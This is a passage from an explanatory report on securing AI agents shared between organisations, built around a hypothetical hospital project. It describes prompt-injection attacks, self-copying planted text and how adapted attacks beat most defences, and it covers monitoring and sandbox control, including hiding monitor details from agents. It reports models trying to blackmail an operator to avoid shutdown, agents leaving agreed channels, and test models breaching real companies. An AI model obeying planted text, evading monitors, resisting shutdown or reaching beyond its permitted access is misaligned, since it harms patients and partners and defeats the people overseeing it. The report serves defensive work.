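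*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging results, from placing two filters around the assistants in *ConVerse*. One filter converts each incoming message into fixed fields, such as a price or a date, and discards everything else. It also replaces names with labels, so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" becomes "hotel_3". The other makes private data less specific before the assistant reads it, for example by replacing a home address with "the Paris area". This filter never sees the outside agent's messages, so they can't influence it.

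| GPT-5 on travel tasks | Attempts that obtained private data |
|---|---|
| No filter | 89% |
| Only the filter on private data | 29% |
| Only the filter on incoming messages | 21% |
| Both filters | 8% |

Across all three subjects, the two filters together cut GPT-5's rate from 85% to 10% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 73% to 17%. Assistants mostly did their tasks about as well as before, or better. The filter on incoming messages worked strikingly well alone, even though it hid none of the user's data. This suggests that many leaks depended on the other agent's persuasion.

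Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model derive the filters' rules from conversations in the same benchmark. They report that the filters also protected users whose conversations weren't used to derive the rules. A different task would need new rules, and fixed fields work better for a hotel booking than for a discussion of an unusual illness.

All these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so the exact rates may no longer hold. Most tested deliberate attempts to obtain data. *Loose Lips* (2026) argues that such tests don't show how often cooperating agents disclose private information by accident. The hospital can avoid relying on any of these rates by withholding data the agent doesn't need.

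### Warning others without spreading the attack

Warnings about attacks need different treatment because the details that help a defender can also help an attacker. AI developers face this problem when they exchange jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, and linked domains face it when one finds planted text and warns the others.

Security teams often mark warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of handling labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

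| Label | Who may receive the warning |
|---|---|
| **RED** | Only the individuals to whom the sender gives it |
| **AMBER+STRICT** | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| **AMBER** | The same people, and clients who need it |
| **GREEN** | The wider community, but not the public |
| **CLEAR** | Anyone |

If the invented company serves 100 hospitals, it may share an AMBER warning with all of them but must keep an AMBER+STRICT warning inside the company. Like conditions in a data space, these labels depend on the recipient's cooperation. They also predate AI agents that read mailboxes, so an employee might respect a RED label while an agent summarises the message for the whole team. Organisations should therefore translate the labels into limits that their software can apply before any agent reads the warning.

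A sender can also divide a warning into parts and give each part its own label. Suppose the diagnostic agent finds planted text in a scanned letter:

- **The general warning** says that someone is hiding instructions in scanned letters. It tells others what to look for and gives attackers little help, so GREEN would be reasonable.
- **The signs of the attack** include the sender's address and a fingerprint of the file. Partners can search their logs for both, but an attacker who sees the list can change them. AMBER would suit this part.
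- **The exact text** lets engineers reproduce the attack and test a repair, but anyone else could reuse it. It should go only to those engineers, under RED.

A warning about a dangerous capability may need a fourth part, the model's harmful output. If a jailbreak produced usable instructions for a weapon, though, the recipient could usually repair its safeguards with just the prompt and a description of the result. Sharing the instructions as well would add a lot of danger and do little to help with the repair.

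Too much caution is also a problem, because a developer that learns only that "a serious jailbreak exists" can't test for it. With ordinary software, researchers often tell the maker about a flaw privately and publish after a repair or a fixed period, commonly 90 days. This works less well for AI models because one attack may affect many companies, and a repair may stop only some versions of the attack. In 2023, researchers used openly available models to find strings of characters that also got past the safeguards of several commercial chatbots. They told the companies before publishing, but there was no single maker whose repair they could wait for.

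The exact text of a planted instruction can also harm the recipient. If the university uses an agent to sort its security reports, an instruction quoted in the hospital's warning could mislead that agent. The hospital should send the text separately, in an encrypted file that only a named engineer can open.

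## Sharing computing power

The university in the invented hospital project lends machines instead of data, which creates a risk on each side. The company's job might damage the cluster or attack other researchers' work. The university's administrators, or an intruder with their powers, might read the hospital's records or copy the company's model while the job runs. Checks on the job protect only the university, so the hospital and the company need some protection from the people who run the machines.

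### Admitting a job to the cluster

Suppose the company wants to run its diagnostic agent overnight. The university could set these rules.

| Step | Rule for the company's job | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Vouching** | The company names a responsible employee, whose access it can suspend | Nobody answers for a job that misbehaves |
| **Software** | The job starts from a package that the university has approved | Someone substitutes another program |
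| **Network** | The job can reach the hospital's gateway and nothing else | The agent attacks outside systems |
| **Isolation** | The job has whole machines to itself, with no administrator rights | The agent reads other researchers' files |
| **Quota** | The job gets 40 processors for up to 24 hours | One job crowds out the rest |
| **Logging** | The university records who ran what, where and when, but not the text the agent read | Nobody can reconstruct an incident |
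| **Clean-up** | The university stops leftover programs, wipes storage and memory, and cancels credentials | The next user finds patient records |

The university can't vet every employee of every guest, so it relies on the company to vet its own. Scientific grids have long worked this way. LCG/EGEE's *VO Security Policy* (2005) required each research community to register only people who had accepted its rules, to keep accurate contact details for them and to be able to suspend them.

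Approving the software gives less protection with an agent than with an ordinary program, because an agent may write and run new programs during the job. The university therefore also has to limit what any program inside the job can do. Clean-up also matters more, because an agent trying to finish its task might schedule a program to run after the job ends.

Network rules also prevent accidents. In *IT Security for complex infrastructures*, Groep (2026) describes how, in June 2023, a researcher rebuilt the same Python software for every job, on well over 4,000 processor cores. Groep warns that downloads on this scale will eventually flood the Dutch research network. The university can avoid this by keeping its own copy of common software.

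A short time limit on jobs makes security updates easier to install. *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) reports that jobs at the University of Bath could run for a week, so emptying the cluster for an update could take a week or more. With a one-day limit, staff could install an urgent update the next day.

### Protecting the guest from the host

Encryption protects records on a disk or a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to work on them. Anyone who controls the machine can then read them in its memory. Protected execution, also known as confidential computing, keeps the memory encrypted with a key that the host's software never holds. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this separates the party that runs the chip (here, the university) from the one that secures it (a manufacturer such as Intel) and the one that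 controls the data (the hospital or company).

The guest still needs evidence that the protection is on. Attestation provides it in five steps:

1. The university starts a protected virtual machine, which is an isolated computer created in software, and loads the company's agent into it.
2. The processor measures the software as it loads, which means computing a fingerprint of it.
3. The company sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing this number and the fingerprint, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The number shows that nobody has reused an old report.
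4. The company checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it built.
5. If they match, the company sends the key that decrypts its model, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine.

If the fingerprints differ, the company withholds its key. The hospital should make the same check before it releases the key to its records. But matching fingerprints show only that nobody has altered the approved software. The hospital also needs to know what that software does, so the company has to let the hospital or an auditor inspect the code.

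Intel (TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP) offer this protection on server processors. Nvidia extends it to its data-centre GPUs, the processors that run most large AI models. *C8s* (2026) describes a design for whole clusters, in which each machine's report covers both its main processor and its GPUs.

Protection slows computing only modestly if engineers set the system up well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the same server with protection on and off. Protection slowed running a model by about 1–3% and training one by 10–13%, mostly because of encrypted traffic between chips. Poor settings increased the slowdown for running a model to 30–40%. At 3%, a 100-hour job would take about 103 hours, which would hardly matter to the study. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest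 in low figures, and they assumed that the protection works instead of testing it. Outsiders have trouble testing Nvidia's part because, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), there is too little public information about how it works.

### When the host can open the machine

In 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest protection. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD TEEs*. An attacker could also use the stolen keys to make an unprotected Nvidia GPU appear protected. A guest would see a valid report at step 4 and send its own keys to a machine that the host could read.

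Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks. Some research designs also exclude physical attacks, including *PAL*M* (2026), which excludes attacks that only stop a job from running as well. Schneier objects that this technology is supposed to guard against physical access. For a guest in someone else's data centre, Schneier has the better argument, since the host can always open the machine. But protected execution reduces the number of people the guest has to trust, because dozens of administrators might be able to log in to the cluster remotely, while only a few people have keys to the machine room.

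A valid report doesn't show where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a dishonest operator could run the job on a machine under its physical control and still produce a valid report. It proposes adding a second signature from a security chip that a cloud provider has certified as part of its platform. The guest then relies on the provider to guard the building, which seems reasonable if the provider is a large company with a reputation to lose. The university probably has no such scheme, so the hospital could instead inspect the machine room and require two people to be present whenever anyone opens a server.

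### How scientific grids govern shared machines

The grid that processes data from CERN's detectors had about 1.4 million processor cores at more than 170 institutes around 2024, according to Groep. As in eduGAIN, home institutions vouch for researchers and each computing centre decides what they may do, but here each research community also decides who its members are. EGI, a federation of research computing centres, adds common rules for users. Under its *Acceptable Use Policy and Conditions of Use* (2020), every user must see these rules, and there must be a record that they accepted them.

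Computing centres also have common rules. The security baseline that Groep presents has 12 points. Members must keep logs for at least 180 days, even after they close a service, and take part in security drills. They must also help each other investigate incidents and make sure their suppliers don't break the baseline.

Groep, Atherton and colleagues (2026) explain in *AARC Policy Development Kit Revision* that research groups had to develop such rules because most security guidance assumes that one organisation is in charge. The kit's templates for collaborations of a few tens to a few hundred people would suit the hospital project. One template requires the members to state their purpose in a single sentence. But Groep describes academia as a high-trust environment that can rely on self-assessment and peer review, so the hospital would still need the inspection clause in its agreement.

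EGI's security team can also suspend a user centrally by adding them to a list. National servers collect this list and pass it on to individual centres, so one entry can block the user everywhere. The grid was deploying this system in May 2014, according to *Emergency suspension list in WLCG* (Brillault, 2014).

Central suspension was unreliable at first. In February 2016, only one of 30 national servers passed a check by EGI (2016). Eight didn't respond, and 21 had problems with their access settings. By 2022, EGI still couldn't monitor whether individual centres applied the list, although it was considering sending them test jobs from suspended users. Sending test jobs would also be a good check for the hospital project, because a suspension that reaches the university's server but not its job queue wouldn't stop the user's jobs. Grids are also moving from certificates to tokens, and the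 discussion topics in *Central suspension + token based workflows* include how to carry out a central suspension with tokens.

IRIS, which provides computing for British research, can restrict or suspend a whole community that breaks its security policy until the community shows that it complies again (IRIS, 2023). This gives the community a strong reason to supervise its members, although innocent members lose access too.

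### The 2020 intrusions at European supercomputing centres

In May 2020, a series of intrusions spread between supercomputing centres through their users' accounts. Researchers typically log in to these machines with SSH keys, keeping a private key and copying the matching public key to each machine. Active researchers often have accounts at several centres, so one stolen private key may open all of them. This can happen even if the centres have no agreement with one another.

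Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* listed affected systems in Barcelona, Jülich, Dresden, Munich and Zürich. EGI's security team investigated two incidents and, in an advisory quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, described the attacker as "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials". According to WeLiveSecurity (2020), the team also found victims in China and North America but couldn't confirm how the attacker had stolen the credentials.

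Davenport led the response at Bath. ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer, closed to users on 11 May. Late that night, Bath received a warning in an email with a vague subject line. The next evening, Bath's staff blocked outgoing connections from their cluster and confirmed that the intruders had got in. They took the cluster offline on 13 May and reopened it on 22 May. Davenport's team believed that the intruders had "leapfrogged" from other centres where Bath's users had accounts.

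A centre that holds a user's public key can't tell whether the private key on the user's machine has a password. SSH also stores a list of the machines a user has connected to, which an intruder can use to find other machines to attack.

Warnings spread poorly between organisations. Jülich told the German branch of Cray, ARCHER's supplier, which told Cray's British branch, which told ARCHER. The regional centres kept information to themselves, and Bath's email system classified messages about the incident as spam. Partners should therefore exchange telephone numbers for their security staff before an incident.

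They also have to decide how many credentials to cancel. ARCHER replaced every password and key. The Flemish centres had found nothing abnormal but still revoked all keys users had uploaded before 20 May, according to VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020). Bath required password changes only from users who had been active on the cluster, because its students were about to start online exams. It could do this only because it knew who had used the cluster while the intruders were there.

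EGI (2020) said on 20 May that there was so far no evidence of harm to its federation's data centres. The grid's rules may have helped protect them, but the attacker may simply have preferred other targets.

Agents could make such an attack worse if they carry keys to many systems and work when nobody is watching. The diagnostic agent should therefore carry only its short-lived token for the hospital.

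### When sensible agents exhaust a common pool

A guest can also cause trouble without breaking any rule. Suppose the study has grown, and the university gives it 1,000 processor-hours a day for ten agents. Each agent receives 80 cases a day, arriving evenly, and needs one processor-hour to read each. An agent can also spend a second processor-hour checking its answer, which is sensible if hours are available.

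| Agents that check every case twice | Hours needed | When the pool runs out | Cases unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | It doesn't | 0 |
| Two | 960 | It doesn't | 0 |
| Three | 1,040 | 23:05 | 31 |
| Five | 1,200 | 20:00 | 133 |
| Ten | 1,600 | 15:00 | 300 |

If all ten agents check every case twice, the pool is empty by 15:00 and 300 of the 800 cases go unread. If only one agent skips its second checks, the pool lasts just 47 minutes longer, so no agent can solve the problem alone.

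Piatti and colleagues studied a harder version of this problem in GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents share a resource such as a lake of fish. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a lake that holds up to 100 units. Whatever the agents leave doubles each round up to that limit, and the stock collapses if it falls below five. If five agents each take ten units a round, they leave 50, the lake refills, and they collect 600 units over 12 rounds. If each tries to take 12, they empty the lake in the third round and collect only 160.

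*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that few of the models in the original experiment sustained the resource, mostly because they failed to reason about the long-term effects of their catch. Those models are now old, and newer experiments address more specific questions. *Kant-Q* (2026) trained simple learning agents, which aren't language models, on the GovSim fishery. When the agents received a reward for their total catch, the lake survived all 12 months and they caught an average of 113 tons each, close to the maximum of 120. But they divided the catch unequally, and 16% of the monthly catches were above the sustainable share. A shared pool can therefore appear well managed even when some of its users get too little.

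Agents may also be poor at limiting one another. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents wrote rules for a fishery and voted on them. In the harshest setting, the fishery couldn't support all five. The agents readily drafted rules to remove members but almost never passed them. If a cluster is short of capacity, its host shouldn't wait for the guests' agents to vote on who has to stop.

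The study's daily quota recovers from overuse more easily than a lake does, because it refills at midnight however much the agents used. With a yearly allocation, overuse in January could leave nothing for December. Overuse can also do lasting damage to some shared resources. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies language-model agents that share an energy store, and it lists lost storage capacity among the harms of draining the store too far.

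The university could prevent the shortage with quotas, prices or automatic throttling. A quota of 100 hours per agent would let each agent read its 80 cases and check 20 of them again. Quotas are easy to enforce, but they waste hours when work is uneven. If one agent had 120 cases and another had 40, the busy agent would leave 20 unread while the other had 60 hours to spare.

Prices work better when some tasks are worth more than others. Suppose an hour of computing time is worth ten points to an agent's principal when used for a first reading and two when used for a second check. At any price between two and ten points an hour, the agents would pay for first readings and skip second checks. However, agents may misjudge what their work is worth, and a principal with a large budget could outbid one with more urgent cases.

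Throttling slows or delays less important work when capacity is short. The university's software could allow a second check only if enough hours remained for the cases still expected that day. This would work on both even and uneven days, provided the forecast was good and agents couldn't present second checks as first readings. AI companies already combine quotas with throttling. Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use Claude Code, its programming agent, in each five-hour period, and lowered the limits for some of them at busy times. When it obtained more computing power in May 2026, it doubled the five-hour limits and stopped lowering them at busy times, Tom's Hardware reported.

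A combination would suit the study best. The university could guarantee each agent 60 hours and throttle use of the other 400. The agent with 120 cases could then finish them. If a faulty agent got past the throttle and used up the shared hours, the other nine could still read 60 cases each.

### Renting computing power from a rival

Some AI developers now rent computing power from a direct competitor. SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok models, and three other developers agreed in 2026 to rent capacity from SpaceX.

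| Guest | Price and term | Notice to end the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months | 90 days |
| Google | $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 | 90 days |
| Reflection | $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029 | 90 days, after the first three months |

Anthropic's terms come from a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), Google's from Wccftech, and Reflection's from Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic needed the capacity because it had planned for tenfold growth, but demand was rising at an annual rate of 80 times.

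Axios reported that Anthropic would use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre while xAI ran on Colossus 2. Keeping the two companies in separate buildings would be a useful safeguard, but SpaceX's later filing describes Anthropic's agreements as covering capacity at both sites, and SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 at Colossus 2. The reported terms cover price, capacity and notice, but not whether tenants use protected execution or who may open their servers.

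Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said on social media that the company reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if a guest's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". This condition was not in the press release, and neither Fortune (2026) nor Euronews (2026) could establish whether it was in the contract. Willison presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

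A host does need a way to cut off a dangerous guest. IRIS has a better version of the rule because it suspends communities for breaking a written policy and restores their access once they comply. The hospital project's agreement already needs written criteria for disconnecting a partner, and it should also set out how the company can regain access.

Governments share computing power too. In October 2026, Canada joined EuroHPC, a European network with 14 supercomputers. According to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, Canadian researchers and businesses will be able to apply to use JUPITER, in Germany. JUPITER is at Jülich, one of the centres that intruders reached in 2020, so the safeguards on accounts that researchers hold in several countries will matter there.

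The United Arab Emirates plans to set up a supercomputer in India under rules that Indian authorities define, and all data will stay under Indian jurisdiction, according to Geo News' *UAE to build 8-exaflop AI supercomputer in India* (2026). G42, an Emirati company, and Cerebras, an American one, will deliver the machine. If their engineers can maintain it remotely, they may be able to read the data even if it never leaves India and remains under Indian law.

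## Lending agents and admitting visiting ones

The university's rules for guest jobs protect its cluster from the company's diagnostic agent. They do not specify who reads the agent's prompts, who stops it if it misbehaves or who may replace it with a newer version. The answers depend mainly on where the agent runs and who built it.

### Three arrangements

An agent can stay in its home domain and send requests to the host, or it can run on machines inside the host domain. Its owner can instead give the host access to the underlying model so that the host can build its own agent.

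| | Agent stays at home | Agent runs inside the host domain | Host builds its own agent on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sees prompts and outputs?** | The home domain sees everything, and the host sees only the requests and its own replies | The host, unless protected execution hides them | The host, and the model's owner too if the model runs on the owner's servers |
| **Whose safeguards operate?** | The home domain's on the agent, and the host's at its gateway | The host's on machines and network, plus any that the home domain packs with the agent | The host's on the agent, plus the owner's filters if the model runs on the owner's servers |
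| **Who can stop it?** | The home domain, while the host can only refuse requests | The host, at once | The host can stop the agent, and the owner can cut off a model on its own servers |
| **Who updates it?** | The home domain, perhaps without the host noticing | The home domain supplies a new version and the host installs it | The host updates the agent, and the owner updates the model unless the host holds a copy |

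If the agent ran on the company's own machines, the company would receive every record the agent read, and copies could end up in its logs and backups. The hospital could close its gateway, but the agent could keep working with the records it already had. Running the agent inside the hospital would keep the records there and let hospital staff end its process in seconds. The company would then bear more of the risk, because its model would be on the hospital's machines and the company would see only the logs that the hospital released.

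The hypothetical project combines these two arrangements, since the agent runs inside the university but outside the hospital. If the agent misbehaves, the university can stop the job, but the hospital can only refuse the agent's requests. The agreement should therefore require the university to stop the job whenever the hospital asks.

If the hospital built its own agent on the company's model, it would become that agent's home domain. Hospital staff would write the instructions, choose the tools and be responsible for the results. This option would give the hospital the most control, but the hospital would need engineers who can maintain an agent.

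A borrowed model may also come with fewer safeguards than the borrower expects. Developers train some safeguards into the model, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Others are separate programs, such as classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs for misuse. A copy of the model's files includes only the trained safeguards, and whoever holds the copy can train the model to stop refusing. Even on the developer's servers, the separate programs may be turned off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that kept their safety training during security tests but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring. A host should ask which safeguards are running and who runs each one.

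Better technology may let two parties combine a private model with private data. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and others. The pilot tests a small Gemini model on confidential questions inside a cryptographic "box", so that nobody can use the questions to improve a model's later scores. A hospital's agent would be harder to isolate this way, because doctors have to read what it finds.

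### Monitoring an agent without taking the records away

The company won't lend its agent without monitoring it, and the monitoring needs the agent's logs. The hospital doesn't allow logs containing text from patient records to leave the machines named in the agreement. Replacing patients' names with placeholders would still leave test results and passages from doctors' notes in the logs. The agreement could include a clause setting out which rule takes precedence, but one party would then lose a safeguard it had said it would keep.

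Suppose someone has planted an instruction in a scanned letter in one patient's file, telling the agent to report no disease. The agent obeys, while still opening only permitted records and sending its finding to the right place. Whether anyone notices depends on how the parties have arranged to monitor the agent.

With local monitoring, the company supplies software that runs beside the agent and reads the full log there. The software sends the company only a coded alert, such as "possible planted text" with the patient's random label, and can pause the agent within seconds. The hospital has to inspect the software before running it, because a monitor that can send free text could leak records. The company also can't read the passage that caused an alert, so it may struggle to find out what went wrong.

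False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions, five of them harmful, and the monitor catches four of those but also flags 1% of the harmless actions. It raises about 104 alerts, about 100 of which are false. If every alert stopped the agent, the study would make little progress. The monitor should stop the agent only for clear violations, such as a request for a record outside the schedule, and leave the other alerts for a person to review.

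Redacted logs give the company the time of each action, the tool, the record's label, the destination and the size of the message, but no free text. The company could spot an agent that opened unusual records or sent far too much data. It would miss the planted letter, because an agent that obeys the letter produces the same log entries as one that honestly finds no disease.

A jointly appointed monitor is a person or firm that both parties choose. It reads the full logs where they are stored and reports its conclusions to both. It could find the letter and explain the failure, but perhaps not until days later.

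The value of a visitor's report depends on what the visitor may see and publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's work under two different sets of terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on that risk report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers got METR's main conclusions and a description of the gaps, but couldn't check much of the reasoning.

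In the hospital project, the logs may reveal patients' details and the workings of the company's agent. The hospital and the company should each be able to redact their own secrets but not veto the report, and the monitor should be free to say what it had to leave out.

The parties can combine all three methods. The local monitor can stop the agent, and the company gets a redacted log every day. The full log stays encrypted where the agent ran until an alert gives the joint monitor a reason to open it. The company gives up reading the full log, and the hospital accepts that an outsider may sometimes read it.

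### How planted text spreads between agents

Planted text can do more damage if the agent that obeys it also copies it. Suppose the letter also tells the agent to copy the letter's instructions into the finding. The hospital's filing agent reads the finding, obeys, and includes the same text in a message to the university. Each message comes from a known partner with a valid signature, so every identity check succeeds. In 2024, researchers demonstrated this kind of self-copying text in email assistants in a laboratory.

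Whether an attack grows depends on how many other agents each misled agent misleads. If a misled agent passes the attack text to five others and each has a 30% chance of obeying, it misleads 1.5 on average, and the attack spreads. If the chance is 10%, it misleads 0.5 on average, and an attack that starts with one agent reaches about two in total before it dies out. An imperfect defence can therefore stop an attack from spreading widely, though it doesn't help the first agent that reads the text.

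Moltbook, a public social network where AI agents read each other's posts, opened in late January 2026 and quickly attracted attackers. Researchers at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway examined 72 hours of activity and counted 506 posts with attempted prompt injections, about 2.6% of the posts they collected.

This figure counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many agents obeyed. It also covers only three days on a new site that almost anyone could join. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind some 1.5 million registered agents, and that people could post while posing as agents. Three organisations that have vetted one another should expect fewer attempts, although the letters the hospital scans still come from strangers and could contain some.

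### How well the defences work

The simplest defence is to treat foreign text as data. Software marks everything from outside, and the agent's instructions tell it never to follow anything inside the marks. But the model reads the marked text alongside its real instructions and may still obey it.

Splitting the work between two models offers firmer protection. The first model has no tools and turns the letter into fixed fields. The second has tools but receives only those fields. Between organisations, a gateway can enforce this by rejecting any message that doesn't fit the agreed fields. If planted text still gets through, a list of allowed destinations limits the damage, because the network blocks records sent to any other address.

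How well a defence performs in published tests depends heavily on whether the attackers could adapt to it. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each. Most of the defences had originally seemed to stop nearly every attack, but the adapted attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. One set of tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as handling email and making bank payments, with instructions planted in what the agent reads. A defence that marks text from outside sources let through as few as 1% of the benchmark's standard attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

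CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zürich, can protect an agent without recognising an attack. It combines a reader that has no permissions with a controlled interpreter, which runs a program written only from the user's request and blocks forbidden transfers. With this protection, the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and had to process nearly three times as much text. CaMeL controls what the agent does and where data goes, but a planted letter could still make the reader wrongly report that a blood test was normal, and a doctor would have to catch the error.

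Abdelnabi and colleagues' two filters apply similar ideas to conversations between agents, but an attacker who studied the filters might get past them more often than the attacks in *ConVerse* did.

Developers have also made the models themselves harder to mislead. In August 2025, Anthropic tested a browser-operating agent on 123 cases of text planted to mislead it. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new defences and 11.2% with them. By November, it reported a success rate of about 1% against a newer model with better safeguards. These figures don't measure whether the defences made the agents worse at ordinary work. Even at a 1% rate, a hospital that received 1,000 hostile letters would expect about ten to succeed.

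Organisations should therefore set permissions on the assumption that some attacks will work. In October 2025, Meta recommended that an agent working without human supervision have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching private data, and changing things or communicating with outsiders. The diagnostic agent must read scanned letters and private records, so it shouldn't be able to send anything out unless a person or a strict gateway checks the message first.

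### Keeping an agent inside the agreed channels

An agent can leave the agreed channels even if nobody attacks it. A partner's agent might suggest moving a slow exchange from the gateway to ordinary email, and the visiting agent might agree to get the work done. The gateway could then no longer check or record the exchange. An agent may also leave the agreed channels when its task is impossible. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline or a task has no solution.

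The university's network rules block every route except the one to the hospital's gateway, but even an allowed destination may need limits. If the agent can write free text to a folder that outsiders read, it can send records out without connecting to a forbidden address.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, extend this approach to whole markets of agents. They argue that many agents with different skills could together become as generally capable as a person, even if no single agent is. They would keep such agents in a sandbox, separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. A completely closed sandbox would be safest but of limited use, so they favour a gated one, where designers define every channel in or out and software monitors what passes through.

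In the invented project, the gates might be:

- **Records in:** the hospital's gateway supplies only the records in the schedule.
- **Findings out:** the agent sends fixed fields to a doctor, who decides what to do with them.
- **New versions in:** the university installs an update only after the parties approve it.

Each agent would also have its own sandbox inside the common one, so that a misled agent can't reach the others directly. Tomašev and colleagues add automatic brakes that act in stages, from slowing one agent to pausing all non-essential activity. A stop must also reach any work the agent has passed to others, so the system has to track these subtasks. Tomašev and colleagues also want a safe way to restart, which matters because people will hesitate to use a brake if a false alarm ruins a week's work.

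Tomašev and colleagues call the main difficulty the "leakage problem". Agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world, but any channel that allows this could also let something harmful out. A person could verify each important output, but Tomašev and colleagues accept that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check it. If a doctor needs three minutes to check each finding, 500 findings take 25 hours and two million take 100,000, so human review works for the study but wouldn't for the hospital's whole database. They say that finding the right rules for the gates will require building and testing prototypes, beginning with narrow uses.

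They would also hide the monitoring details from the agents, to make the monitoring harder to evade. The hospital's partners still need those details to judge whether the monitoring is adequate. The hospital can give the details to named staff and keep them out of any document an agent can read.

### When two rivals tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour. This was a version of the third arrangement, as each company ran its own tests on models that stayed on the other's servers. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models, because filters that blocked dangerous requests would have hidden how the models responded.

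They published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with dangerous requests, while o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models. All the models it studied, including Claude, sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid a shutdown. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the developer's rules when a user's request conflicted with them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions, whereas OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes. Each company used its own tests and knew its own models best, so small differences between the companies' models mean little.

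The exchange also shows that a lender can withdraw a borrowed model. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use. OpenAI replied that evaluating competitors' systems is standard practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. A host that depends on a rival's model should get a separate written right to test it, so that a commercial dispute doesn't end the safety work too.

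### When test models reached real companies

In 2026, several developers learned that an outside tester's environment had failed to contain their models. The tester, Irregular, is a security company that builds simulated networks where AI models try to find hidden information. Developers use these tests to judge how dangerous a model is before releasing it. The developer is the home domain, and Irregular is the host.

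On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during such tests. It had searched 141,006 runs and found this in six. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts the first search had missed, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported a similar disclosure by Meta on 5 August. Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, according to the Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

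Network isolation was the boundary that failed in Anthropic's tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the connection was open.

The companies assign responsibility for this differently. The Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network* quotes Meta's spokesperson blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular accepts in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its environment had internet access unintentionally. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. It says neither company knew about the open connection until July and both could have checked more thoroughly, but it planned its repairs as if it alone were responsible.

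Irregular ran the environment, so it had the most direct control over isolation. But Anthropic shares the responsibility, because it had removed the classifiers from its models and told the models they were offline without making sure they were. It later found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. A home domain that switches off one safeguard because the host supplies another should get proof that the host's safeguard is working. Neither company's account mentions an earlier rule about who had to verify the isolation before each run.

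| Boundary | What failed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Network isolation** | Neither company checked every route to the internet | Anthropic requires testers to block internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation |
| **Scope of the task** | The prompts didn't limit where the models could look | Prompts must state what is in and out of scope, as instructions and not as claims about the environment |
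| **Choice of targets** | One fictional company had the same name as a real website | Irregular plans to recheck names before each run |
| **Monitoring** | Nobody noticed while the runs were under way | A live monitor must alert a person and end any run that leaves its scope |

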